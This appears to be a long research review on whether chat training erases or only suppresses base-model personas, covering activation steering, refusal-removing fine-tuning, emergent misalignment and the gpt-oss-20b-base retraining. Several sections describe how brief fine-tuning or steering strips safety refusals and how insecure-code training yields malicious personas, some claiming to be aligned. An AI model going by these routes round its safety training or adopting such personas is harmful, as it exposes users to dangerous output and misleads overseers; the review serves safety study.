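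Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles. In all three models, the first direction runs from roles like bard and ghost to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default assistant is almost at the evaluator end of this direction, but well away from both ends of each of the next nine.

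The model may have many characters even though there are few directions, because averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of what makes each answer distinctive. In ordinary chats, the role directions accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects content and syntax, which may include much of what makes a particular writer recognisable.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as

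a = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the fully in-role vectors),

with the default assistant answering the same questions. Adding a multiple of a to the activations moves the model towards the assistant, and subtracting it moves the model away. The axis points in much the same direction as the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles).

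The axis hardly depends on which roles are used to build it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt it for Qwen3 32B from 30 roles and 50 questions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original. Because the axis is an average over roles, it contains almost no information about any single one, so any detail in a steered character must come from the prompt or the network itself.

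### Steering in both directions

To test steering away from the assistant, Lu and colleagues picked 50 roles near the assistant's end of the axis, such as a lawyer and a debugger. They gave each model a role and asked it questions like "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" Without steering, the models typically played these roles while still identifying as an AI.

All three models dropped the assistant's identity more often when steered away from it. Qwen tended to invent human identities. In the debugger role, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and in the economist role, it answered as someone from São Paulo. Gemma tended toward nonhuman identities, and Llama produced both kinds about equally.

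Neither the prompt nor the axis contained Alex Carter or São Paulo, so the network must have supplied them. This is fairly weak evidence for suppression, because an ordinary chat model can also invent an economist from São Paulo when asked for a short story. Steering mainly changed whether the model would speak as Carter when asked who it was.

With stronger steering, the characters start to sound alike. Gemma's judge said "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft", its psychologist called the mind a theatre, and its statistician described sample size as whispering secrets. Llama and Qwen also became mystical and theatrical under the strongest steering, though Qwen often invented people before reaching that point.

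The geometry may explain this. Suppose the assistant is at 10 on the axis and the average role is at 4. Subtracting 6 takes the model to the average role. Subtracting 15 takes it to −5, which may be beyond any role the model has learned, so there is no reason to expect a well-drawn character there.

Steering towards the assistant makes the model harder to draw into other roles. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate substantially, mostly because the models gave harmless answers, and steering away raised it slightly. Lu and colleagues also propose activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations fall below a threshold on the axis. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per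 cent without lowering overall scores on four capability tests.

Models also move along the axis during conversations without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for a particular author's voice moved the model away, while requests for checklists and explanations kept it close. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of insider information and returned to the assistant's usual range after the user asked for several explanations.

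The distance between a chat model's internal state and the assistant doesn't identify which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Drift therefore shows that the model is less tied to the assistant character, but not that it has recovered the base model's range of characters.

### The same directions in base models

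If pretraining created these directions, they should also exist in base models. Lu and colleagues fed the chat model's in-role answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and recorded its activations. The two models' first three principal components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and their vectors for the same role had similarities above 0.99.

The second result may be weaker evidence than it looks, because average activations often share a large component whatever the text. If that component is ten times as long as the part specific to each role, two roles with nothing else in common would still have a similarity of 0.99. The principal components are better evidence because the researchers subtracted the average before computing them.

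A bigger problem is that the chat model wrote all the text. The experiment shows that the two models represent the same answers similarly. It can't detect a voice that only the base model can produce, because that voice would never appear in the answers.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the base models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters already in the base model. Like the URIAL prompt, this test shows where the assistant came from but not what happened to the base model's other characters.

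Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did the reverse, which is more useful here. They steered a chat model with directions taken from its base model. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Since base models don't reliably follow system prompts, the researchers described a man called Alex who had the trait and let the model write what he would do. To get the direction for each trait, they took the average activations for this Alex and subtracted the average for an Alex with the opposite trait.

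The resulting directions still steered the final chat model towards the traits. Even directions from the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining had some effect, and later ones generally worked better. The effect weakened mostly during the DPO stage of post-training, where Karouzos and colleagues also saw the instruct version lose diversity.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. This is the best evidence from inside a chat model that the base model's characters survive post-training, because the directions come from pretraining alone. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that directions for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining hardly affected its chat version.

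But four traits are a small and unrepresentative sample. A useful assistant has to recognise malice, rudeness and jokes in what users write, so post-training may preserve those directions. It is much less likely to preserve a minor dialect or the phrasing of a temperance campaigner. A chat model could respond to a push towards "impolite" and still have lost most of the base model's rude characters.

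### Wrappers and bypasses

The idea that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place predates this work. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) examined networks trained on artificial tasks with explicit rules. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It usually added what they call a wrapper, a minimal transformation on top of an ability that makes the ability appear to have changed. When they trained a network further on a task that needed the hidden ability, the ability returned within a few training steps.

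In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found much the same in GPT-2 medium, a small language model. They worked out how the model represents toxic language and trained it with DPO to avoid producing any. The trained model kept its toxic capabilities but bypassed them, and a simple intervention made it toxic again.

Both are clear cases of suppression, but of narrow abilities in small or artificial settings. A modern chat model goes through several stages of training on millions of examples, and more recent comparisons suggest that this changes some parts of a network more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base and post-trained models store knowledge in largely the same places and have similar directions for truthfulness but different directions for refusal.

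*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B to study why a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. The mechanism already exists in the base model. The ten strongest components for retrieving an answer had almost identical average effects in the two versions (0.118 and 0.117), while post-training amplified the components that carry the user's opinion. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the models' behavior, where the effects of character descriptions mostly kept their direction and often grew stronger.

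Post-training does seem to add some new concepts. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of concepts from the activations of two models, with a separate direction for each concept in each model. If a concept's direction has almost no length in the base model, the concept looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many concepts that looked exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were not. Standard crosscoder training penalises long directions, which can shrink a direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept. After correcting for this, they still found concepts specific to the chat model, including false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal.

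That corrects the simplest version of the wrapper idea, but Minder and colleagues focused on what chat training adds. We would learn more about lost characters from the concepts that exist only in the base model, which their method also identifies. Someone could check whether any of these correspond to a dialect, a genre or a kind of speaker.

*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) offers some evidence that instruction tuning does more than add a thin layer on top of the old network. It finds that tuning alters how models process repeated information, and it cites Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that tuning changed what the network attends to and rotated some of its internal representations towards users' tasks. These changes don't show that any character has gone, since a network can process text differently and still produce the same characters.

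Another approach is to put some of the base model's weights back. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced a continuous band of a chat model's layers with the corresponding base layers. They chose the band with a toy task, such as naming a random digit from 0 to 5, where variety and obedience are both easy to measure. The best band had 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 11 in Gemma 2 9B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B. They report that the hybrids wrote substantially more varied poems, stories and jokes with little loss of quality.

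The restored layers may have supplied the variety, so the result doesn't show that the chat model still had it. It does suggest that the narrowing is uneven across the network. The two sets of layers also work together, which would be surprising if post-training had thoroughly reorganised the model.

### Characters or caricatures

None of these studies tests whether a steered character matches the base model's version of the same character in quality or variety. Lu and colleagues recorded what kind of speaker each answer seemed to come from, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored how strongly it expressed a trait, so a caricature could do well on both measures. The measures that Kang and colleagues used for Reddit conversations would suit a test in which a steered chat model and its base model continue the same threads.

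Steering a chat model towards complex characters may be hard. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for directions for 53 traits in two chat models, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models don't show by default, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. But steering Qwen towards two such traits at once sometimes weakened both, which never happened when one of the two was already a default. The researchers applied both traits at full strength, so weaker steering might work better. The problem could still affect a character such as a furious and funny campaigner, who needs two traits that a chat model doesn't usually show.

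Zeng and colleagues also show that failing to find a direction in a model is weak evidence that the model no longer has it. They couldn't extract a direction for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples they needed. But a direction taken from a fine-tuned version worked on the original.

The range of roles may also vary by language. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction in 31 languages, Qwen3 32B was fully in role in 82 per cent of answers in languages that are common on the web, but 38 per cent in rare ones. The Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.378 with the English one, compared with 0.886 between two separate Swahili runs. No human checked the translations. The study also had no base model for comparison, so the weaker role-play could come from scarce pretraining text as easily as from post-training.

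The closest thing to a test for caricature compares steered models with real people. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the chat model Qwen3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They used the average difference in activations as a direction for the user's role. Steering along it made the model's requests much shorter and more casual. Their score for resembling a user's requests rose from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale, higher than when the researchers told the model to write like a user.

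Behaviour was harder to get right. The researchers had the model play a confused student in maths tutoring sessions and compared it with real students. The table gives the share of messages that showed each behaviour:

| | Real students | Unsteered model | Strongly steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
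| Clarifying questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate, but it made the student doubt and make mistakes far too often. It barely changed the excess of clarifying questions. A language model's rating of overall similarity to the real students rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5.

A detailed prompt did much better, with the unsteered model scoring 3.50 when given a profile of the particular student and the length of the real messages. When Jeong and colleagues combined strong steering with a profile of a student's writing style, the score fell from 3.49 to 3.20, and the student's individual features became less distinct. The direction represents an average user, so steering strongly along it makes different students more alike.

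## Brief fine-tuning that removes safety training

A short fine-tuning run can remove most of a chat model's refusals. This is good evidence that safety training suppresses harmful answers without erasing the ability to write them. It is much weaker evidence that the chat model keeps the base model's range of characters, though people often cite it as proof that the base model is still there, because a model can stop refusing and still speak as an assistant. In one set of experiments, harmful fine-tuning even made chat models worse at playing other people.

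### How quickly refusals disappear

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakens a chat model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones.

Later experiments found that fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how often chat models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests before and after a brief run on ordinary instructions. The rate rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. Extra safety training beforehand, which had brought the rate to zero, didn't prevent the increase. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports rates above 70 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful data in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and a similar loss of safety in a 14-billion-parameter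 Qwen model, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

All these models date from 2024. For newer ones, the closest evidence comes from a control condition in Costa and Vicente (2026), *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. After fine-tuning on harmless code, alignment scores (out of 100) on eight open-ended questions fell from 93.1 to 82.1 in Qwen3 235B and from 88.8 to 83.5 in Qwen3.5 397B, but didn't fall in GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. These scores don't measure refusals, and the Qwen models also became much less coherent, which could account for some of the drop.

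Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the process that turns recognition into refusal. They decoded the hidden state at each layer as if it were the last, to see which words the model favoured at that point. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the safety-trained model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model at the first token of the reply restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because a model computes its next token directly from the final layer.

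Refusals are also easy to restore. Training on ten examples of safe behaviour brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. Starting the model's answer with an apology, without any training, cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one safety-trained version of Llama and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another. This doesn't show that any safety training survived, because Qi and colleagues got a similar result with base models that had no safety training. The recovery from ten examples suggests more strongly that some survived, but it needs to be compared with the number of examples a base model would require.

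Besides weakening refusals, the fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent. Qwen's score fell by less than five points.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a general explanation for this fragility in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call language models elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Elasticity combines resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, with rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to it faster when trained in the opposite direction.

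The test for resistance started by fine-tuning a base model, θ0, on one dataset and saving it after each third of the data, which gave checkpoints θ1, θ2 and θ3. Each checkpoint then answered a set of new prompts. "Forward alignment" meant training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers, such as θ1 on the answers from θ2. "Inverse alignment" meant training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers.

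The inverse direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. For Llama 2 7B trained on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going from θ2 to θ1 and 0.202 going from θ1 to θ2. If these are the usual averages per token, the model gave a typical token a probability of about 85 per cent and 82 per cent respectively. The smallest gap was 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721). Ji and colleagues reason that if going back is easier than going forward, something must be pulling the model towards its pretrained state.

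But none of these runs goes back to θ0. Even θ1 has had a third of the fine-tuning, so the experiment shows only that a partly trained assistant can readily imitate a slightly less trained one. The result also has possible explanations that don't involve pretraining. θ2 has already been trained on all of θ1's data, while θ1 hasn't been trained on the next third. The earlier checkpoint's answers may also be more predictable, which would lower the loss for any model trained on them.

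In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues started from base models. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on varying amounts of positive film reviews, then on negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive training had higher scores at first, which fell faster and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpreted the drop as rebound and the levelling-off as resistance close to the pretrained distribution. The scores alone can't confirm this interpretation, because a model that writes negative reviews could match a base model's average sentiment without having its variety of reviewers.

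### The compression argument

The theory behind elasticity treats a language model as a text compressor. The number of bits it needs for a text x is

L(x) = Σ −log₂ p(x_k | x_0, …, x_(k−1)).

Suppose that one model has to compress a huge pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a tiny additional dataset D₃. It has limited capacity, so it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset. Ji and colleagues compare how the compression rates γ₁ and γ₂ of the first two datasets change as D₃ grows (after a normalisation that makes the datasets comparable). With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, they derive

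dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, a little new data disturbs the compression of the alignment text roughly 10,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the loose one, which stands for the small dataset, stretches much further.

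The proof assumes that text contains only two kinds of token, and it represents each dataset as a tree of possible continuations, cut off at a depth that depends on the model's size. It also assumes that the probabilities in all the trees follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main theoretical limitation.

The theorem also assumes that the model is trained on all three datasets together, which seems a more serious assumption for fine-tuning. Developers train on them one after another and usually don't go back to the pretraining text, so the most recent data could matter more than its size suggests.

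Even if the theorem applies, it doesn't predict a return to the base model. On Ji and colleagues' reading, the new data makes the model worse at compressing both kinds of text, and far worse for the alignment text. That would explain why alignment is the first thing to go, but not how the model would get any better at pretraining text. (The sign is also confusing. They define the normalised rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so strictly an increase means better compression, yet they interpret it as worse.)

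### Rebound in both directions

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains rebound without reference to the size of the pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the token in the training text and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently predicts. If the model's aligned answers all start the same way, most of the decrease falls on the same few tokens.

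In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force on alignment is

−π₊ · Σ p₊(i)² + π₋ · Σ p₋(i)².

Here π₊ is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned, π₋ is the probability that it won't, and p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of the next token i in the two cases. The sum of squares is 1 if the next token is always the same and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely options. A strongly aligned model is therefore pushed away from alignment and a strongly misaligned one towards it, and the push is stronger when the answers are narrower.

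In experiments, models trained to be safe quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe answers, and misaligned models recovered just as quickly when trained on harmless ones. Safety training on a single refusal template wore off faster than training on varied refusals, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. So a quick reversal doesn't show that pretraining in particular caused it.

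A model whose fine-tuning has been reversed also differs from the original. Huang and colleagues trained base models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the score roughly matched the original, and then trained towards the behaviour again. The longer the initial training had lasted, the faster the model relearned. This happened with safety, misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews. The result doesn't depend on their theory, which covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data and describes forces they couldn't measure directly.

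It also helps interpret the recovery from ten examples. A chat model that has lost its refusals probably still carries traces of its safety training that make refusals easy to restore, so in that respect it is closer to a chat model with its refusals suppressed than to a base model.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on a narrow task seems to bring out a different character, and researchers disagree about where that character comes from.

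Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that nothing new emerges. On this reading, the fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment and the base model's behaviour resurfaces. He compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model: the base model, the chat model and the chat model after training on insecure code. For nine datasets, he measured the probability that each version gave to 400 existing answers, and the entropy of its predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Four of the datasets give a fair picture:

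| Answers | Log-probability: base | Chat | Insecure | Entropy: base | Chat | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| General instructions | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Toxic | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Implicitly toxic | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 | 2.11 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

The insecure model's probabilities are much closer to the base model's than to the chat model's. Its internal activations also move towards the base model's in the later layers, at least along the direction that separates the base model from the chat model.

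However, the same thing happens on harmless text, which suggests that the change isn't mainly about harm. The original chat model gives low probability to anything it wouldn't have written, and the fine-tuning seems to raise that probability. The insecure model also overshoots, giving a typical truthful answer about 9,000 times the probability the base model does.

Entropy is the better measure of range, and the insecure model recovered much less of it. Across the nine datasets, it closed only 25 to 44 per cent of the entropy gap between the chat model and the base model. It can therefore make a given answer about as probable as the base model does while spreading probability over fewer alternatives. Like Lin and colleagues' comparison, the experiment covers only replies to a user.

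The erosion reading also conflicts with Betley and colleagues' finding that the same insecure code did not cause misalignment when the user's request explained that it was for education. If any training on such code wore away the safety training, the explanation shouldn't matter. Giordani found that training with and without the explanation pushes the chat model's weights in different, often opposing directions. He takes this to mean that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its text.

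Emergent misalignment may arise because fine-tuning selects a malicious persona, rather than because it erodes safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activations before and after the fine-tuning. They found several features associated with misaligned personas, of which a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. They also produced emergent misalignment in models without any safety training, which erosion can't explain. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

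If the toxic persona came from pretraining, then at least one character other than the assistant survived post-training. But a model that answers every question as that persona just has a different narrow default. A base model can also voice kind, dull and confused people, so a model that had really returned to base behaviour should produce a mixture of characters.

The malicious character isn't always consistent, either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on six kinds of narrowly harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems.

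### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente propose that the harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to represent different people and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. This could happen alongside a shift towards a darker assistant, but it has the opposite implication for recovery, because the model would lose range along with its restrictions.

The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B, each in three versions: the original chat model, one fine-tuned on insecure code and a control fine-tuned on secure code. Each version played 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. In each role, it rated 30 items about moral values from 0 to 5, answering every item ten times. The researchers call the original chat model "base", but the experiment did not include a pretrained base model.

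Susceptibility measures how much the personas' average ratings differ from one another. It is the standard deviation of those averages for each question, averaged over the questions. Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, so it is high when a persona answers consistently.

After insecure-code training, susceptibility rose by 70 per cent on average and robustness fell by 75 per cent. The personas differed more, but their ratings also shifted to the extremes, so the rise in susceptibility may not be a gain in range. For example, the tour guide and an accountant who would have answered 3 and 4 might now answer 0 and 5, a larger but less subtle difference.

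GPT-4o is the clearest case, because its ordinary answers stayed coherent:

| GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score (0–100) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Coherence score (0–100) | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Moral ratings at either extreme | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality ratings at either extreme | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Repeated moral ratings at least 4 points apart (of 3,000 persona–item pairs) | 0 | 2 | 109 |

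The personality ratings come from a second questionnaire. Fine-tuning on secure code barely changed how far the personas differed in these ratings, while fine-tuning on insecure code increased susceptibility by 88 per cent.

The controls show that harmless fine-tuning causes much of the instability. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced robustness by 60 per cent on average, compared with 75 per cent for insecure code. The two groups of models differed more in how far their answers varied. When answers varied, those from the secure-code models usually differed by one point, while those from the insecure-code models more often differed by two or more. In a further test on two Qwen models, fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial and sports advice raised susceptibility by only 4 to 16 per cent, and several of those increases were small relative to the measurement error.

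A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the results. None of the four insecure models did detectably worse on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when asked to look up numbers in a table under the same response instructions. A switch to an evil character doesn't explain everything either. When the original models played toxic people, they rated care and fairness low, but the insecure models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly.

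Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3, recording its activations for 1,000 personas and calculating the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the personas vary equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if they vary along only one, it is 1. In the final layer, the insecure model's ratio was 10.5 per cent below the original's, about 7 percentage points more than the control's drop. Averaged over all layers, the difference from the control was only half a point. With one training run per condition, this is modest support for the idea of a collapse.

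### Losing a restriction and regaining a range

Giordani found the fine-tuned model close to its base model, while Costa and Vicente found it damaged. Both can be true, because a model can give harmful replies roughly the probability the base model gave them and still be bad at distinguishing a tour guide from an accountant. Giordani's measure uses text that someone else has already written, so it can't show which people the model would portray, or how well.

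The questionnaires don't show a lasting loss of characters either. They test how a model picks a number for a persona, and a model that now tends to give extreme ratings might still write convincingly in several voices. Some of the fall in robustness could even be movement back towards the base model. Chat models make unusually confident predictions, and anything that spreads their probabilities out again will make repeated answers less consistent. Without a pretrained base model's answers to the same questionnaires, we can't tell how much of the change is damage and how much is movement back towards the base model.

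The collapse result is the more relevant of the two to characters, because the models had to play people who weren't in the fine-tuning data. If removing safety training uncovered the base model's range, these personas should have become more nuanced, and they didn't. This is a reason to doubt that brief harmful fine-tuning recovers characters, but it is only weak evidence against suppression. The fine-tuning data consisted of one assistant's answers, so the training replaced one narrow voice with another and did little to train the model to recover the others.

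## Retraining gpt-oss-20b to continue ordinary text

In August 2025, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to undo post-training directly by training the chat model gpt-oss-20b on ordinary web pages until it continued text like a base model. The resulting model, gpt-oss-20b-base, produces several kinds of web writing, but nobody has measured its range, and OpenAI hasn't published the original base model for comparison. Later experiments with novels provide stronger evidence that chat models keep what they learned in pretraining, though they concern memorized sentences more than voices.

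Morris started from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models whose weights OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as reasoning models with strong instruction following and tool use. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris first tried clever prompts, which didn't work, and changed his approach after a conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a very small change might bring back base-like behaviour. This is the suppression hypothesis, so base-like behaviour after such a change is some evidence for it, unless the new training text explains the behaviour equally well.

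### A low-rank adapter

Morris made the change with a low-rank adapter, often called a LoRA. A network's layers multiply their inputs by large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in a matrix W. A low-rank adapter leaves W alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The small number r is the rank. A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has 9 million entries, but a correction of rank 10 needs only 2 × 10 × 3,000 = 60,000. The correction computes ten numbers from the layer's input, and these determine how much of each of ten fixed directions it adds to the output.

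Morris, writing as jxm, reports in the download's model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, that he trained 60,162,048 parameters in three of the model's 24 layers, or 0.3 per cent of the total of nearly 21 billion. He then added the correction to the original weights, so the published model has no separate adapter.

The percentage makes the change sound smaller than it is. The adapter's 60 million parameters take up about 120 megabytes at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only about 1.25 megabytes to bring base models to their best scores for following instructions. Morris's training probably used only part of the adapter's capacity, but that capacity is large enough to hold a lot of new information. The adapter's size therefore doesn't show that everything the model now writes was already in it before he trained it.

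Low-rank adapters also tend to preserve what a model could do before. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which the old and new tasks use separate directions. Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but can forget the old one, while a low-rank update can learn the new task and keep the old one if the new task requires only a low-rank change. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes experiments on programming and maths in which adapters kept a model's outputs diverse but learned the new tasks less well than full fine-tuning. In Morris's case, the old task is acting as an assistant, so we should expect the retrained model to keep much of its assistant behaviour.

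### What the retrained model writes

The training text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. VentureBeat reports that it consisted of around 20,000 documents. Given the limit on their length, that is fewer than 200 million tokens.

The model card shows nine continuations. After a greeting, the model wrote a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry. When asked its name, it wrote a reply from Tiffani, who is 19 and loves to sing, and then wrote the other person's next message. It followed a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions, and extended "google.com/" into what looks like an advertising link. After the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it wrote the next three lines with a mistake at the end, followed by invented nonsense.

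An assistant would rarely reply like this, so the model's default has clearly changed, but part of the change may come from the prompt format. The model card's instructions are to leave out the chat template, and Yun and colleagues found that removing the template makes chat models' output more varied even when their weights stay the same. A fair comparison would require running the original gpt-oss-20b on the same nine prompts without a template.

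The experiment starts from a chat model, so it could show that the effects of post-training are reversible. The main difficulty is that the training text may have taught the model the habits it lacked, such as writing comments, quizzes and forum chatter. A sample of web pages probably includes many examples of each. Morris kept the format close to that of pretraining so that the model would resume free writing without learning anything new. 20,000 documents are also far too few to teach a network English or general knowledge, but the chat model already had both.

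Morris could have distinguished recovery from relearning by removing one kind of text, such as sermons, from the web pages before training. If the retrained model could then write sermons as varied as its base model's, while the original chat model could not, the retraining would have recovered something it hadn't taught directly.

Nine samples, one per prompt, are also too few to measure the model's range of characters. For Reddit alone, Kang and colleagues collected 8,192 continuations from each model, using 1,024 conversations. Tiffani shows that the model can answer as someone other than an assistant, but we don't know whether a hundred more attempts would produce many different characters or mostly cheerful teenagers like her.

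Even with a good measure of range, nobody outside OpenAI could compare Morris's model with the original base model. VentureBeat reports that Morris claims to have "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", but not its weights. Outsiders can't calculate that error, and it could be large, because training on FineWeb moves a model towards typical web pages and OpenAI may have used different text. VentureBeat also mentions critics who suspected that the gpt-oss models had trained heavily on synthetic data. If that was true of pretraining, a faithful copy of the base model might sound less human than Morris's model does.

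Kang and colleagues compare a model's perplexity on human text with its perplexity on its own output, a test that could be run without a matched pair. Base models have about the same perplexity on both, and gpt-oss-20b-base might well too. But training on human text pushes a model towards that result whether it uncovers old characters or teaches new ones.

Without the base model, researchers also can't run the same training from base weights for comparison. They could do this with a family such as Llama or Qwen, where the base and chat versions are both public. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to compare how well the extraction works on other chat models, such as Qwen's.

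### How much of the assistant is left

The retrained model sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt is formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. With its original template, it can still reason through problems, though Morris expects it to reason less well than before. Lin and colleagues showed that an ordinary base model can also act as an assistant when the prompt suggests one, so these behaviors aren't strong evidence that the recovery failed.

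Post-training teaches a model how the assistant talks, and also trains it to treat any text as part of a conversation with the assistant. In Kang and colleagues' formula, that tendency belongs to p(z|c), the probability the model gives each possible speaker. The remaining assistant behaviour suggests that the adapter may only have weakened this tendency, so that the model no longer responds to a bare sentence as the assistant by default. The model's ability to write as each of the other speakers belongs to a separate term, p(u|c, z), and could be anywhere between intact and badly damaged.

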